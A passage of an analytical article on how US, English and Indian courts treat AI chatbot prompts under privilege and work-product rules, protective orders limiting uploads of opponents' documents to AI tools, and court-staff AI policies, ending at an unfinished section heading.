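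Patti also told Gilbarco that its preoccupation with Warner's use of AI "needs to abate", and noted that it had no case law for its theory, only an article that posed rhetorical questions. In the same order, he denied Warner access to two of Gilbarco's internal investigation reports, reasoning that both sides were trying to obtain each other's thinking.

The two February rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because Patti did not decide whether attorney-client privilege covered Warner's chats, and Rakoff did not apply the civil rule on work product. They do disagree about whether a party's own preparation deserves protection if no lawyer asked for it.

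### Two state rulings in June 2026

In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the plaintiff company had a lawyer, but one of its principals used ChatGPT himself. The company refused to hand over his conversations, and Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read them privately before ruling. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), he agreed with Warner and with *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal case that also concerned an opponent's confidential documents. He rejected the argument that a non-lawyer necessarily waives work product protection by giving information to ChatGPT.

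Foley & Lardner describe this as an express split from Heppner. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* reports that Dorfman found Heppner did not apply and used the Texas rule on work product. By that account, he distinguished Rakoff's decision more than he contradicted it. The result still goes further than Warner, because the man who used the chatbot was neither a lawyer nor representing himself.

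Dorfman found that several of the logs were protected, but The Texas Lawbook notes that he did so in a minute entry, a brief record of a ruling, which was not final. He left open whether anyone had uploaded documents in breach of a protective order. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* highlights another part of the ruling, an inventory of the documents that had gone into the tool. Anyone who has used a chatbot freely for a year would struggle to compile such a list without the chat history. Deleting chats promptly may protect a client's confidences but leave her unable to show a court what she uploaded.

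In *Assini v Hayward*, a New York Supreme Court case, John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used AI to help draft his court papers. National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs bypassed him and subpoenaed an AI provider for his prompts, uploads and outputs, arguing that the material bore on his factual claims. Recchio asked the court to cancel the subpoenas, and on 4 June Justice Fischer did so, holding that AI-assisted drafting can qualify as protected preparation for litigation.

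Recchio could object because he knew about the subpoenas. A provider's promise to notify customers of legal demands therefore matters even to someone with a good claim to protection.

New England Biz Law Update's *Are AI prompts privileged?* (2026) reported in July that several courts had reached the same conclusion about people without lawyers, although rulings on AI and work product overall still conflicted. Heppner, Warner, Tate Group and Assini are all trial-level decisions, which other judges need not follow. The New York Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name, and Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* predicts that the state's Appellate Division will take up the question.

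### The dispute over Rakoff's reasoning

Rakoff's ruling on attorney-client privilege is easier to defend than his ruling on work product. Courts interpret the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them. Drawing on Ira Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege*, Rakoff wrote that every recognised privilege rests on "a trusting human relationship", in this case with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline for breaking them. If Heppner had discussed his defence with a well-read friend, prosecutors could have questioned the friend, and it would be odd if consulting a company's software gave him more protection.

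Some commentators object that typing a prompt is more like writing in a cloud-based word processor than talking to a friend. Rakoff answered that using a word processor isn't intrinsically privileged either. That is a good answer to most of Heppner's claim, since he wanted protection for new documents that no lawyer had requested, but it doesn't address text that was already privileged before it was entered into a chatbot. A lawyer's letter of advice stays privileged even if the firm wrote it in a cloud-based program and the software company holds a copy. The commentators can fairly ask why a copy held by an AI company should have a different effect.

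Rakoff's best reply is the privacy policy, because a supplier that promises confidentiality differs from one that reserves a right to disclose the text in a dispute. But in his footnote he mentioned the policy only as a further reason, after stating that sharing the information with Claude and Anthropic was itself a waiver. Taken literally, that statement would also threaten privilege in email and cloud storage, which lawyers have used for years with their regulators' approval. It is more plausible to read the footnote as limited to a client who, on his own initiative, put his lawyers' advice into a consumer service. Clark Hill likewise recommends reading the ruling narrowly because of its particular facts.

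The exception for use directed by a lawyer is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. If Heppner's lawyers had emailed him asking him to outline his defence with Claude, Anthropic would still have received the same words under the same privacy policy. If the policy made the exchanges non-confidential, the email would not have changed that. Rakoff did not decide that a directed client would win. He wrote only that Claude "might arguably" have been the lawyers' agent, perhaps for this reason.

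### Why the remark in Munir did not decide that case

English lawyers usually cite the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) as Munir, after the second of the two immigration cases it covers. Three judges heard the cases separately and gave a joint decision under the "Hamid" jurisdiction, a power to examine whether lawyers have met their professional duties. They had to decide whether to refer two legal representatives to their regulators. According to the Law Gazette, the decision was dated 17 November 2025 and published on 19 February 2026.

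The remark about privilege comes from the other case. Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser, had cited a court decision that did not exist. When the judges asked how he used AI, he said he had put draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve the wording and uploaded Home Office decision letters for it to summarise. He now accepted that this was a data breach.

The judges observed that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" was "to place this information on the internet in the public domain". They wrote that this would breach client confidentiality and waive legal privilege. A lawyer who did it should, they said, tell the regulator and would be advised to consult the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. In their view, "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot could summarise documents without these risks.

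None of this affected the outcome. Mohammed had already reported himself, so the judges did not refer him, but they said that they would otherwise have done so over the false citation. In Munir's case, they referred the solicitor Zubair Rasheed because the court papers contained false citations and he had failed to supervise his brother, who drafted them. No opponent was asking for a document that either representative had uploaded, so nobody argued about privilege. The judges' remark on privilege is therefore *obiter* in English law, meaning that later courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

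One of Mohammed's examples shows that the judges had little need to examine the point. A decision letter from the Home Office, the client's opponent, would not normally be privileged because it isn't a communication between the client and her lawyer, though it may contain sensitive personal details that an adviser must keep confidential. The emails explaining the letter to the client are more likely to be privileged.

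Law firms have described the remark differently. DAC Beachcroft call it one of the tribunal's "broader observations" in a decision whose immediate focus was inaccurate authorities. Slaughter and May's *Privilege and AI hallucinations* says the court "held" it, and Hill Dickinson's *One wrong click* says it leaves little room for doubt. The judges gave the remark prominence by repeating it in their general conclusions and in the summary at the top of the decision. That makes it an important warning about professional conduct, which was the subject before them, but it is still an observation and not a ruling on privilege.

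### What the remark gets wrong about hosted models

The judges seem to have used "open source" to mean a service open to the public, as opposed to one that an organisation has secured for itself. The term normally means that anyone can obtain a program's code, and in that sense ChatGPT and Copilot are both closed commercial services. An open-weight model is much closer to open source, yet a law firm can run one on its own computers without sending any text outside the firm.

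A chat with ChatGPT is not in the public domain, because other users cannot look it up. In the copyright litigation, news publishers needed months of argument and several court orders to obtain a sample of users' chats, which would have been unnecessary if the chats had been public.

The mistake matters because English privilege depends heavily on confidentiality. A client can show privileged advice to an outsider in confidence without losing the right to withhold it from everybody else. If ChatGPT publishes the text, confidentiality is lost and the claim to privilege fails. If only one company holds the text, a court has to look at what that company promised, who could read the text and whether it might be used for training. The privilege also belongs to the client, and the judges did not explain how an adviser's careless upload could waive it without her knowledge.

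The warning still matters for lawyers. Under consumer terms, a provider's staff may read client papers and the provider may train on them, which can breach the duty of confidentiality even if no member of the public sees them. English guidance for judges gives a similar warning about public chatbots. The vocabulary is faulty, but it is sensible to distinguish services that keep a customer's text confidential from those that do not. The product's name is a poor way to tell them apart, however, because companies sell the same chatbot under both consumer and commercial terms.

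### One chronology and four users

Suppose someone uses a model to prepare a chronology for the dismissed employee's case. The prompt includes her account of a year of meetings, notes on the dates she isn't sure of, and her lawyer's advice that one of her claims is weak. The employer finds out and demands the prompts and answers. The table applies the reasoning of the three decisions to four versions of these facts. In the last version she has no lawyer, so the prompt contains no legal advice.

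| Who used the model | Reasoning in Heppner | Reasoning in Warner | Remark in Munir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her lawyer, on commercial terms | Work product: probably protected. Privilege: undecided | Work product: probably protected. Privilege: not addressed | Privilege kept if the service counts as "closed" |
| The employee, on her lawyer's instructions | Work product: probably protected. Privilege: arguable, but weak on consumer terms | Work product: probably protected. Privilege: not addressed | Depends on the service; the instruction makes no difference |
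| The employee alone, with a consumer chatbot | Neither protection applies | Work product: probably protected, as in Tate Group. Privilege: not addressed | Privilege lost |
| The employee without a lawyer, with a consumer chatbot | Neither protection applies, on a literal reading | Work product: protected | Privilege lost |

The lawyer's instruction matters most under Heppner, because Rakoff's test for work product covers material prepared "at the behest of counsel", but it doesn't make a consumer service confidential. A careful lawyer would therefore put the instruction in writing and also give the employee an account on the firm's commercial plan. Debevoise & Plimpton's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) advises clients in this position to state in their prompts that they are acting at counsel's direction. It also suggests recording in the privilege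 log, which lists the documents a party withholds and why, that the user expected confidentiality. The statement in the prompt is useful evidence of a real instruction, but an employee who added it without being asked would be no better off than Heppner.

If she acts alone, the result depends on the court. A federal judge in a civil case could apply the text of Rule 26(b)(3) and protect her notes as a party's preparation for litigation, while a judge who followed Rakoff would order her to produce them. Under either approach, her lawyer's advice is the part of the prompt most at risk. Work product protection may keep the chat from the employer, but if the footnote in Heppner is right, she has waived attorney-client privilege over the advice. The employer could then try to obtain the lawyer's original email.

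The employee without a lawyer does best in the American decisions so far, with the possible exception of Heppner. Rakoff's test requires a lawyer to be involved, and she has none, but Heppner had lawyers and Rakoff did not consider a person in her situation. Applying his test to her would mean that only people who can pay for a lawyer can prepare a case in private. Courts have good reason to avoid that result, as Patti and Fischer both did.

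English law could also be more favourable to the employee acting alone than the remark in Munir implies. Rakoff held against Heppner the fact that he had shared his thoughts with a third party. In England, such sharing does not necessarily defeat privilege, because litigation privilege extends to confidential communications with third parties, and the employee could argue that her exchanges with the provider qualify. The argument's success would depend on the terms of the service, and a consumer contract that permits training and human review would make it difficult.

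### The lawyer on commercial terms

In an older ruling, from August 2024, a federal judge in California protected prompts that lawyers for copyright owners had written to test ChatGPT. Law360's *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that the judge classed the prompts as opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's own thinking and gets the strongest protection. The lawyers had not waived that protection by quoting some of the results in their complaint. The ruling did not settle whether sending a client's confidences to a provider ends attorney-client privilege, because the waiver argument was about publishing results in court papers.

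Anthropic argues that sending text to a chatbot does not end privilege, by analogy with translators and document-review companies. Rakoff's reference to *Kovel* gives this argument good support, since it accepts that privilege can cover outsiders when a lawyer needs their help. Debevoise & Plimpton are more cautious, concluding that enterprise versions should strengthen a privilege claim but do not guarantee that it will succeed.

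However, Anthropic is an interested party because it sells the service, and lawyers will buy less of it if they fear losing privilege. None of the decisions discussed here involved a lawyer sending a client's privileged text through a commercial API. A judge who faces that case will therefore have to reason from the contract, the provider's actual access to the text and the older rules about lawyers' helpers.

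For the employee's chronology, the lawyer can avoid much of the risk by editing the prompt to remove the advice that one of the claims is weak. The model can put the events in date order without it.

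## Court orders on putting an opponent's documents into AI tools: Morgan, Jeffries and Airbnb

An employee who pastes her own notes into a chatbot puts her own case at risk. In a US lawsuit with her employer, she will also receive the employer's documents through discovery, the process in which each side must give the other relevant material before trial. Pasting those documents into the chatbot puts the employer and the colleagues described in them at risk. The employer and colleagues did not choose the service and may never find out which one she used.

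The work product rules do little to protect documents an opponent produced in discovery, because those rules depend on whether text is likely to reach the user's opponent. The opponent already has these documents and is concerned about who else might get them, so it relies on the protective order.

When Sohyon Warner won protection for her ChatGPT material, she was already under an order that forbade uploading protected documents "onto any AI platform", as the discovery lawyer Phil Favro notes in *A New eDiscovery Frontier*. Later in 2026, federal magistrate judges in Colorado and Kansas wrote or enforced more detailed restrictions.

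### What Morgan and V2X each proposed

*Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026) is a discrimination and retaliation case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. Archie Morgan, a manager, sued his former employer without a lawyer. V2X says it fired him after a workplace complaint and an investigation that drew on more than 30 witnesses. The protective order let either side mark material as confidential, including medical and financial details, personnel information and trade secrets.

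Both sides appeared to be using AI. V2X asked Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell to add an AI clause to the order and to make Morgan say which tool he used. Morgan agreed to a clause but proposed different wording.

Under V2X's version, a party would need written permission from the side that produced a document before sending it to any software, unless the user could delete the text and had checked the security, privacy controls and contracts of any other provider the software passed it to. The clause also banned using the text to train AI models. It named ChatGPT, Harvey, Claude and Bard, which Google had since renamed Gemini.

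Morgan's version required a "secure, closed-circuit environment". It ruled out any service whose terms let the provider train on uploads or have its staff review them.

The judge thought Morgan's wording dealt mainly with unauthorized access by outsiders, when the danger with popular AI services is what the provider itself may do with the text. She preferred V2X's approach but found its clause over-engineered and unclear to Morgan, because the company had tailored it to its own contracts with AI suppliers.

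### The clause the judge wrote

Her own clause bars both sides from putting confidential information into an AI platform unless the provider's contract does all of the following:

- It prohibits the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model".
- It prohibits disclosure to third parties, except where this is essential to deliver the service. Any such third party must accept obligations at least as protective as the court's order.
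- It gives the user the ability to remove or delete all the confidential information on request.

A party that relies on such a contract must keep written documentation of these protections.

The judge's clause is looser in one respect than Morgan's proposal, which she rejected as too weak. Morgan's proposal would have excluded services whose staff review uploads. The judge's clause restricts only disclosure to third parties, and a provider's own employees are not third parties. It could therefore allow a service that never trains on text but lets its safety staff read flagged prompts.

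The judge began her order with a plain-language summary for Morgan, in which she told him that he could not put confidential information into standard ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or similar platforms. Later in the order she acknowledged that the clause would, at least for now, exclude "most, if not all, mainstream low-to-no-cost AI".

Other courts have used shorter clauses. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, describes a Minnesota order from July 2025 that bans uploading confidential data to any generative AI platform. That rule is hard to break by accident, but it also bans services that protect text well. Two criminal cases in Washington state produced a different test, which excludes an AI tool if anyone who has not agreed to be bound by the protective order keeps rights to the data. Bush expects few AI companies to accept the terms of an order made for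 a single case. He recommends the Colorado clause as the starting point for ordinary commercial litigation, because a lawyer can check it against a contract the provider already offers.

An older protective order may restrict the use of AI tools even if it has no AI clause. Dominguez Braswell noted that the original order in Morgan's case prohibited disclosure "in any fashion", with listed exceptions, so sending a document to a provider that stores it for its own purposes may already have been a violation. Bush says this argument is untested in most jurisdictions.

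### Morgan's own notes and the name of his tool

Morgan claimed that even the name of his AI tool was work product. The judge first held, like the judge in Warner's case, that a person without a lawyer can claim that protection for AI material, because Rule 26(b)(3) does not require a lawyer's involvement.

She distinguished Heppner because it was a criminal case and because Heppner had acted separately from his lawyers. Morgan was both party and advocate, so there was no such separation.

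She also rejected the idea that text loses all privacy once it passes through another company's computers. Nearly all electronic communication does, she wrote, and she asked whether everyone with a Gmail account has given up confidentiality. She drew on two decisions about police searches. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court recognised a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails held by an internet provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that people do not automatically lose that expectation when a third party holds information about them. She acknowledged that search law is separate and borrowed only the principle.

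She thought the case for privacy may be even stronger for chatbots than for email, because companies design chatbots to draw people out. Other judges could reach the opposite conclusion, since a person who confides in a machine without reading its terms may be too careless to deserve protection. Her ruling does not depend on this argument, because she applied the same test for waiver as the judge in Warner's case, and V2X was unlikely to obtain Morgan's chats without a court's help.

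None of this protected the name of the tool, because Morgan had to show that disclosing it would reveal his thinking and had only asserted it. V2X had a legitimate reason to ask, since Morgan appeared to have already submitted some of its confidential information. The judge gave him ten days to name every AI platform he had used with that information, and V2X then had ten days to tell the court whether it wanted any relief.

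The decision treats a chatbot as private enough for Morgan's notes but not for V2X's files because the two raise different questions. Morgan's notes lose their protection from V2X only if he does something likely to put them in its hands. If he uploaded V2X's files, the company's witnesses would have to accept whatever the provider did with their statements, on terms that only Morgan had agreed to.

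### The cost to a litigant without a lawyer

Morgan had complained earlier that V2X was withholding an insurance policy until he accepted limits on his use of AI. He said this created an unfair technological gap, because V2X's law firm had its own AI and cloud systems. V2X handed over the policy before a hearing on the complaint, so the judge never ruled on it.

She did accept that her clause "disadvantages pro se litigants" (people who represent themselves), because the accounts that satisfy it may be available only to organisations or at a price that an individual is unlikely to pay. In a footnote, she asked how such people will keep up as large firms spend thousands of dollars on better AI, but gave no answer. Leben makes the same complaint about ethics rules.

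Under the order, Morgan can still use any AI tool for work that does not involve confidential information, such as researching the law or improving a draft. The judge also strongly cautioned both sides against marking too much as confidential. That warning matters because V2X's lawyers can use AI to analyse the documents V2X marks, while Morgan probably cannot. The clause has no penalty for excessive marking, so Morgan would have to challenge the marks himself.

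### Why Jeffries covers documents that are not confidential

Five days before the Colorado ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc.* The plaintiffs, who live within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City, say its emissions made them ill. They are suing Harcros, Philips and Elementis, which owned or operated the plant, and both sides have lawyers.

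The protective order already had an AI clause for confidential documents. Before using a particular tool, a party had to notify the others and give them a chance to object. It had to use the tool in a secure environment and ensure that all confidential information was deleted when the case ended. It could not let anyone train a tool on the documents unless that tool served only this lawsuit. The defendants asked Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell to apply these rules to everything produced in discovery, and she agreed on 25 March 2026. *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools In Chemical* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a party must now give written notice before it uses an AI tool on any discovery material.

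Mitchell distinguished "open" tools, which are public services that use what people submit to keep developing themselves, from "closed" tools, which meet the conditions in the protective order. The English judges in Munir used similar terms, but Mitchell based hers on what happens to the text. Some services fit neither description well. For example, a consumer account with training switched off does not use the text to train the model, but it may keep the text and let staff read it.

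The clause was extended mainly because text used for training is practically impossible to retrieve. Companies in a large case produce huge numbers of documents, and they may accidentally hand over a privileged letter or forget to mark a trade secret as confidential. They can normally ask for the letter back, but that achieves little if it has already been used for training. A clause that covers only marked documents also doesn't protect one that somebody forgot to mark.

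Mitchell also thought that without the wider clause, the defendants might produce fewer documents or black out more of them if they expected opponents to upload everything to a public service. She therefore thought the restriction would lead to fuller disclosure. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* adds that much of the material in a large case is irrelevant to the claims, so a mass upload can needlessly expose it.

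### The website objection and other weak points

The plaintiffs had a strong counterargument. The order allows them to publish any non-confidential document on a website or give it to a newspaper, as the defendants conceded. It is hard to see why pasting the same document into ChatGPT should be worse, particularly since AI companies also collect text from public websites for training.

Mitchell replied that public AI tools can make information available on a scale not possible before, and that users cannot get it back. Her description of such a tool as a "centralized repository" open to the public overstates the danger, as the remark in Munir did. The concern about mistakes is a better answer. People usually read a document before they publish it, but they may upload 100,000 pages to an AI tool because nobody has read them.

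Her use of the GDPR is less convincing. She noted that the defendants' employees and correspondents had not consented to having their data put into an open tool. But they had not consented to the use of a closed tool either, and consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data under the GDPR. A closed tool does make it easier to comply with other duties, such as security and deletion.

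The plaintiffs also objected on grounds of cost and free speech. They gave no estimate of the extra cost, and Mitchell observed that the rule applied equally to both sides. She answered the free speech objection with a 1984 Supreme Court decision that allows limits on discovery material if there is good cause and the limits do not affect information obtained elsewhere.

Lawyers disagree about how far other courts should follow Mitchell. Boehning and Toal (2026), in *Court Extends Protective Order’s AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials*, think the decision's general message applies to all cases. Bush warns that a party who asks for such a clause in a routine contract dispute may look obstructive. The narrower view fits the decision better, because Mitchell referred to the risks "in this particular case", where the documents came from companies in the chemical industry, which the US government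 classes as critical infrastructure. The plaintiffs had also not directly answered the defendants' argument about deletion, and a better-prepared opponent could have forced the defendants to prove that argument.

### An AI agent with access to Airbnb's files

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas also has a form protective order for more typical cases, with an optional paragraph on AI that is reproduced in its *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders*. Under this paragraph, anyone who submits confidential information to an AI tool must ensure that they can delete the information at the end of the case, that no unauthorised person can see it or the results, and that the environment is secure.

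Airbnb is suing Alan Tillman, who has no lawyer, over trademarks. The two parties adopted the form's paragraph with changes, and the court entered the order on 6 March 2026. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission under a protective order* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the form required parties to "ensure" the safeguards, while the order required any party that "intends to submit" confidential material to "first certify in writing" each safeguard to the other side.

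Airbnb then gave Tillman marketing data, settlement agreements, an expert's report and other confidential documents. In April it reminded him of the procedure for "uploading" documents to AI tools, and he promised to comply. Airbnb's lawyers questioned him under oath at a deposition in July. He said that ChatGPT had helped him draft almost every document in the case but that "nothing has been uploaded". He also acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report.

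In August he explained how both statements could be true. He kept the case files in a folder on his own hard drive and had allowed Codex to access it. Codex is an AI agent from OpenAI that can work with files on the user's computer. When an agent like this uses a hosted model, it has to send the provider a copy of the text to be analysed, while the original file stays on the hard drive. This does not look like an upload because the user never drags a document into a chat window.

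Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled on 2 December that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. At an earlier conference she had said she could not reach any other conclusion "under any read of the English language". Tillman had proposed a narrower definition in which a local file counts as submitted if an AI program intentionally selects, retrieves, indexes or reviews it. Wieland saw no need for that definition and pointed out that Tillman's own conduct met it.

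She could have decided the case on the expert's report alone, since Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed it. She went further by treating access as submission, which also covers files the agent never opened. Although a folder permission by itself sends nothing to anyone, an agent chooses which files to read as it works, and the clause required a certificate before submission. If the duty began only when the agent opened a file, Airbnb would learn about the tool after the text had left Tillman's computer.

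Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using any AI-enabled program on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move it to where his AI tools cannot access it. His deadlines run from 9 to 31 December. He must pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. Wieland refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case or to strike out the filings he had prepared with it. Either side can still file objections to the order with the district judge.

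The refusals kept the penalty in proportion to the harm. Airbnb had an interest in who could read its documents, but the order gave it no similar interest in whether its opponent used a chatbot to write his arguments. A ban on all AI would have handicapped Tillman even in parts of the case that posed no risk to Airbnb's confidentiality.

The ruling also matters to law firms, many of which use assistants that search the firm's whole document system, including opponents' documents. On Wieland's reasoning, a firm under a similar order could break it by connecting such an assistant, even if no lawyer ever asked about the protected files. Before switching the assistant on, the firm would need to put those files in a separate store that the assistant cannot search.

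### What Tillman could not certify

Tillman told Airbnb that he could erase the case folder and the outputs on his own machine, but that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup ...". Robinson observes that the clause required Tillman to certify that he could delete all the confidential information from the tool, which depended partly on systems he could not inspect.

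A large law firm could not have inspected them either. It might have had a better contract and a contact at the provider, but it would still have been repeating the provider's assurance. Tillman's account was at the Business level or above, and OpenAI does not train on Business customers' text by default. The risk that most concerned Mitchell was therefore largely absent, but Tillman would still have had the same difficulty.

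The three orders deal with this uncertainty differently:

| | Morgan | Jeffries | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Confidential information | Everything produced in discovery | Confidential information |
| Training | The contract must prohibit it | Prohibited, except for a tool used only in this case | No separate rule in the model paragraph |
| Retention during the case | Prohibited for training; unclear for other purposes | No separate time limit | No separate time limit |
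| Onward transfer | Only if essential to the service and on equally protective terms | Secure environment required | No access for unauthorised people |
| Deletion | On request | At the end of the case | At the end of the case |
| Certification | None, but the user must keep proof of the contract terms | None, but opponents get notice and can object | In writing, before submission |
| Naming the tool | Not in the clause; the judge ordered it separately | Part of the advance notice | Not in the model paragraph, which tells parties to discuss it |

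The Colorado clause requires a litigant to show that the provider made certain promises, while the Airbnb clause requires the litigant to vouch for what actually happens to the documents. The Airbnb clause protects an opponent better, because the opponent learns of the plan in advance and can hold someone in the lawsuit responsible. But it is difficult for an honest litigant, who can certify less the more carefully he thinks about the provider's backups.

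### Testing the clauses on an API account

Suppose the dismissed employee's lawyer wants a model to compare 40 interview notes that the employer marked as confidential. Her program sends them as plain text through OpenAI's API, with the "store" option off. Under the default terms, OpenAI may still keep the notes in its 30-day abuse monitoring logs, but zero data retention (ZDR) would exclude them from those logs.

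| Order | Ordinary API account with 30-day logs | API account with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan | Doubtful, because the lawyer cannot delete a log on request | Probably acceptable |
| Jeffries | Probably acceptable after notice, unless the employer objects successfully | Acceptable after notice, on the same condition |
| Airbnb | Hard to certify without qualifications | Possible to certify on the strength of the contract |

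**Under the Morgan clause**, whether the ordinary account is allowed depends partly on how "storing or using inputs to train" is read. The more natural reading prohibits only storage for training, which would allow the logs because OpenAI keeps them to detect misuse. Bush also summarises the condition as no training on inputs. A reading that prohibits all storage would rule the logs out. The deletion condition is harder to meet, because API customers cannot choose particular logs to delete and the lawyer could only wait for the log to expire.

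ZDR removes that problem for the logs, but a strict opponent could still object that the lawyer cannot clear OpenAI's prompt cache on request either. The clause also has no exception for disclosure that a court or public authority compels, which is a problem for both accounts. No provider can promise to defy a valid order, so the clause, read literally, might exclude every hosted model. The judge clearly did not intend that, since she expected some enterprise accounts to qualify, but a lawyer who drafts a similar clause should add the exception. The omission matters less with ZDR because the provider has little to hand over.

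**Under the Jeffries clause**, the ordinary account looks like a closed tool, because OpenAI does not train on the notes and the log should expire long before the case ends. The employer could still object that the environment is not secure enough. Favro says a closed tool usually has no human review by the provider's staff, and an account whose logs they can review would not meet that criterion. A ZDR account is easier to defend, provided the lawyer discloses any exceptions in her notice.

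**The Airbnb clause** would require the lawyer to certify that no unauthorised person can see the notes and that she can delete them. The Kansas model order lets litigation suppliers see confidential documents if a party engages them specifically for the lawsuit, but OpenAI's safety reviewers do not really fit that description. Certifying deletion is risky with an ordinary account, as the 2025 preservation order shows. With ZDR, she could certify what the contract provides and disclose that she has not inspected OpenAI's systems. Tillman gave no certificate before he connected his files, so his case does not settle whether a qualified certificate would be enough.

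Even with ZDR, the lawyer has to allow time for deletion. The Kansas model order requires parties to return or destroy confidential documents within a set number of days after the case ends, and leaves the number blank. If the parties write in 14 days and she has uploaded the notes to a searchable index at OpenAI, deleting the index on the last day may be too late, because OpenAI can take another 30 days to remove it. She can avoid this by agreeing a longer period or deleting the index earlier.

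Tillman and Morgan would have had trouble getting ZDR, which is for "qualifying organizations", according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. A litigant with suitable hardware could instead run an open-weight model at home, with no connection to an outside service. Under a clause like Airbnb's, he would still have to certify the safeguards first, but he could check every copy of the documents himself.

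## Rules for judges and court staff: Kerala, New York and England

Protective orders bind litigants and their lawyers. Judges and court staff read the same documents, as well as sealed files and unpublished draft judgments. What they may put into a hosted model depends mainly on their own court's policy.

Kerala, New York and England all keep confidential case papers out of public chatbots but allow hosted tools that the court has approved. They differ on how a tool gets approved, how to treat documents that are already public, and what a judge may do with the output.

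### Kerala: no cloud tools without approval

The High Court of the Indian state of Kerala issued its *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary* on 19 July 2025. The policy applies to judges, court staff, interns and law clerks, according to Dhanam Online's *No AI in judgments*. India TV's *Kerala High Court bans AI use in judicial decisions* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and legal research databases that use AI among the tools the policy covers.

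The High Court was concerned that most popular AI tools run in the cloud, where the provider may access what users enter and use it for its own business. A clerk who enters the facts of a case, personal identifiers or privileged communications could therefore seriously breach confidentiality. The policy tells staff to avoid all cloud-based services except those that the High Court or the Supreme Court of India has approved.

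This is close to a ban on cloud tools, but the High Court can approve exceptions. Even a program that runs entirely on a clerk's own computer needs the court's approval. The High Court has already required trial courts to record witness evidence with Adalat AI, a speech-to-text system, from November 2025.

Judges may not use even approved AI tools to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment "under any circumstances", Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports. Courts must also log every use of AI, including the tool and how someone checked the output, according to Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025). Anyone who breaks the rules may face disciplinary action.

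Jhalnia (2025), in *Bench and Bot*, criticises the policy for binding district courts but not appellate courts. This leaves a gap in confidentiality, because on appeal the file goes to the High Court, whose judges wrote the policy but are not subject to it.

The Kerala High Court does not appear to have published an amendment in 2026. The Gujarat High Court also has a policy, the *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*. It requires assistants to tell the judge when they have used AI, and makes whoever signs an AI-generated text solely responsible for it.

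### New York: a published list of products

New York's policy covers all judges and employees of the state courts. Joseph Zayas, the chief administrative judge, announced it on 10 October 2025 in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025). The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to everything done on a court-owned device and to court work on any other device, including a private phone.

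Staff may use only the generative AI products in an appendix, and only after a training course. The court's technology division decides what goes on the list, which in October 2025 looked like this:

| Product | How the court classes it | Where it runs | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure AI services | Private | The court's Azure Government account | Available, with approval of the cost |
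| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Private | The court's Microsoft 365 account | Available |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can also draw on a user's emails and documents | Private | The court's Microsoft 365 account | Not yet available |
| ChatGPT, free version | Public | OpenAI's public service | Available |
| GitHub Copilot | Public | The court's Microsoft 365 account | Developers and data scientists |
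| Trados Studio, for translation | Public | Amazon's cloud | The courts' language office |

The policy defines a private model as one "under UCS control" (UCS is the court system) that shares no data with any public language model. With Copilot Chat, the court system controls the account and its settings, but Microsoft runs the computers. "Control" here therefore cannot mean possession of the hardware, and the court system relies on Microsoft's contract for whatever it does not control itself.

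Free ChatGPT is on the list, but paid subscriptions are prohibited. Vaquill found that the paid personal plans also share chats for training by default, so banning them does little to weaken the court's confidentiality, even though people tend to assume that a paid service is safer. But the ban also rules out OpenAI's business plans, which have better terms.

Staff may not enter confidential, private or privileged information into any tool that lacks a private model. The policy's examples include docket numbers and party names. A separate rule bans uploading any document filed in court or submitted for filing, even if it is public.

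The court's policy treats public filings as confidential because a judge may seal the case later, or the lawyers may have failed to black out everything they should have. The possibility of later sealing is a good reason. A court can take a sealed document off its own website, but it cannot recall copies held by an AI company, as shown by the order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats. But the court goes too far in telling staff to assume that text entered into ChatGPT "will immediately become public".

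The rule on filings may also restrict more than the court intended. The appendix lists Trados under public tools. If Trados has no private model, court translators cannot use it for filed documents, which are presumably a large part of what they translate.

New York added to the policy in 2026 without replacing it. In January the committee that advises Zayas published its first report, which the New York State Unified Court System announced in *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). A new rule, Part 161, took effect on 1 June, but it governs attorneys. According to the New York State Unified Court System (2026), attorneys may use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it, but must check the result carefully.

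### England: public chatbots and the judges' own Copilot

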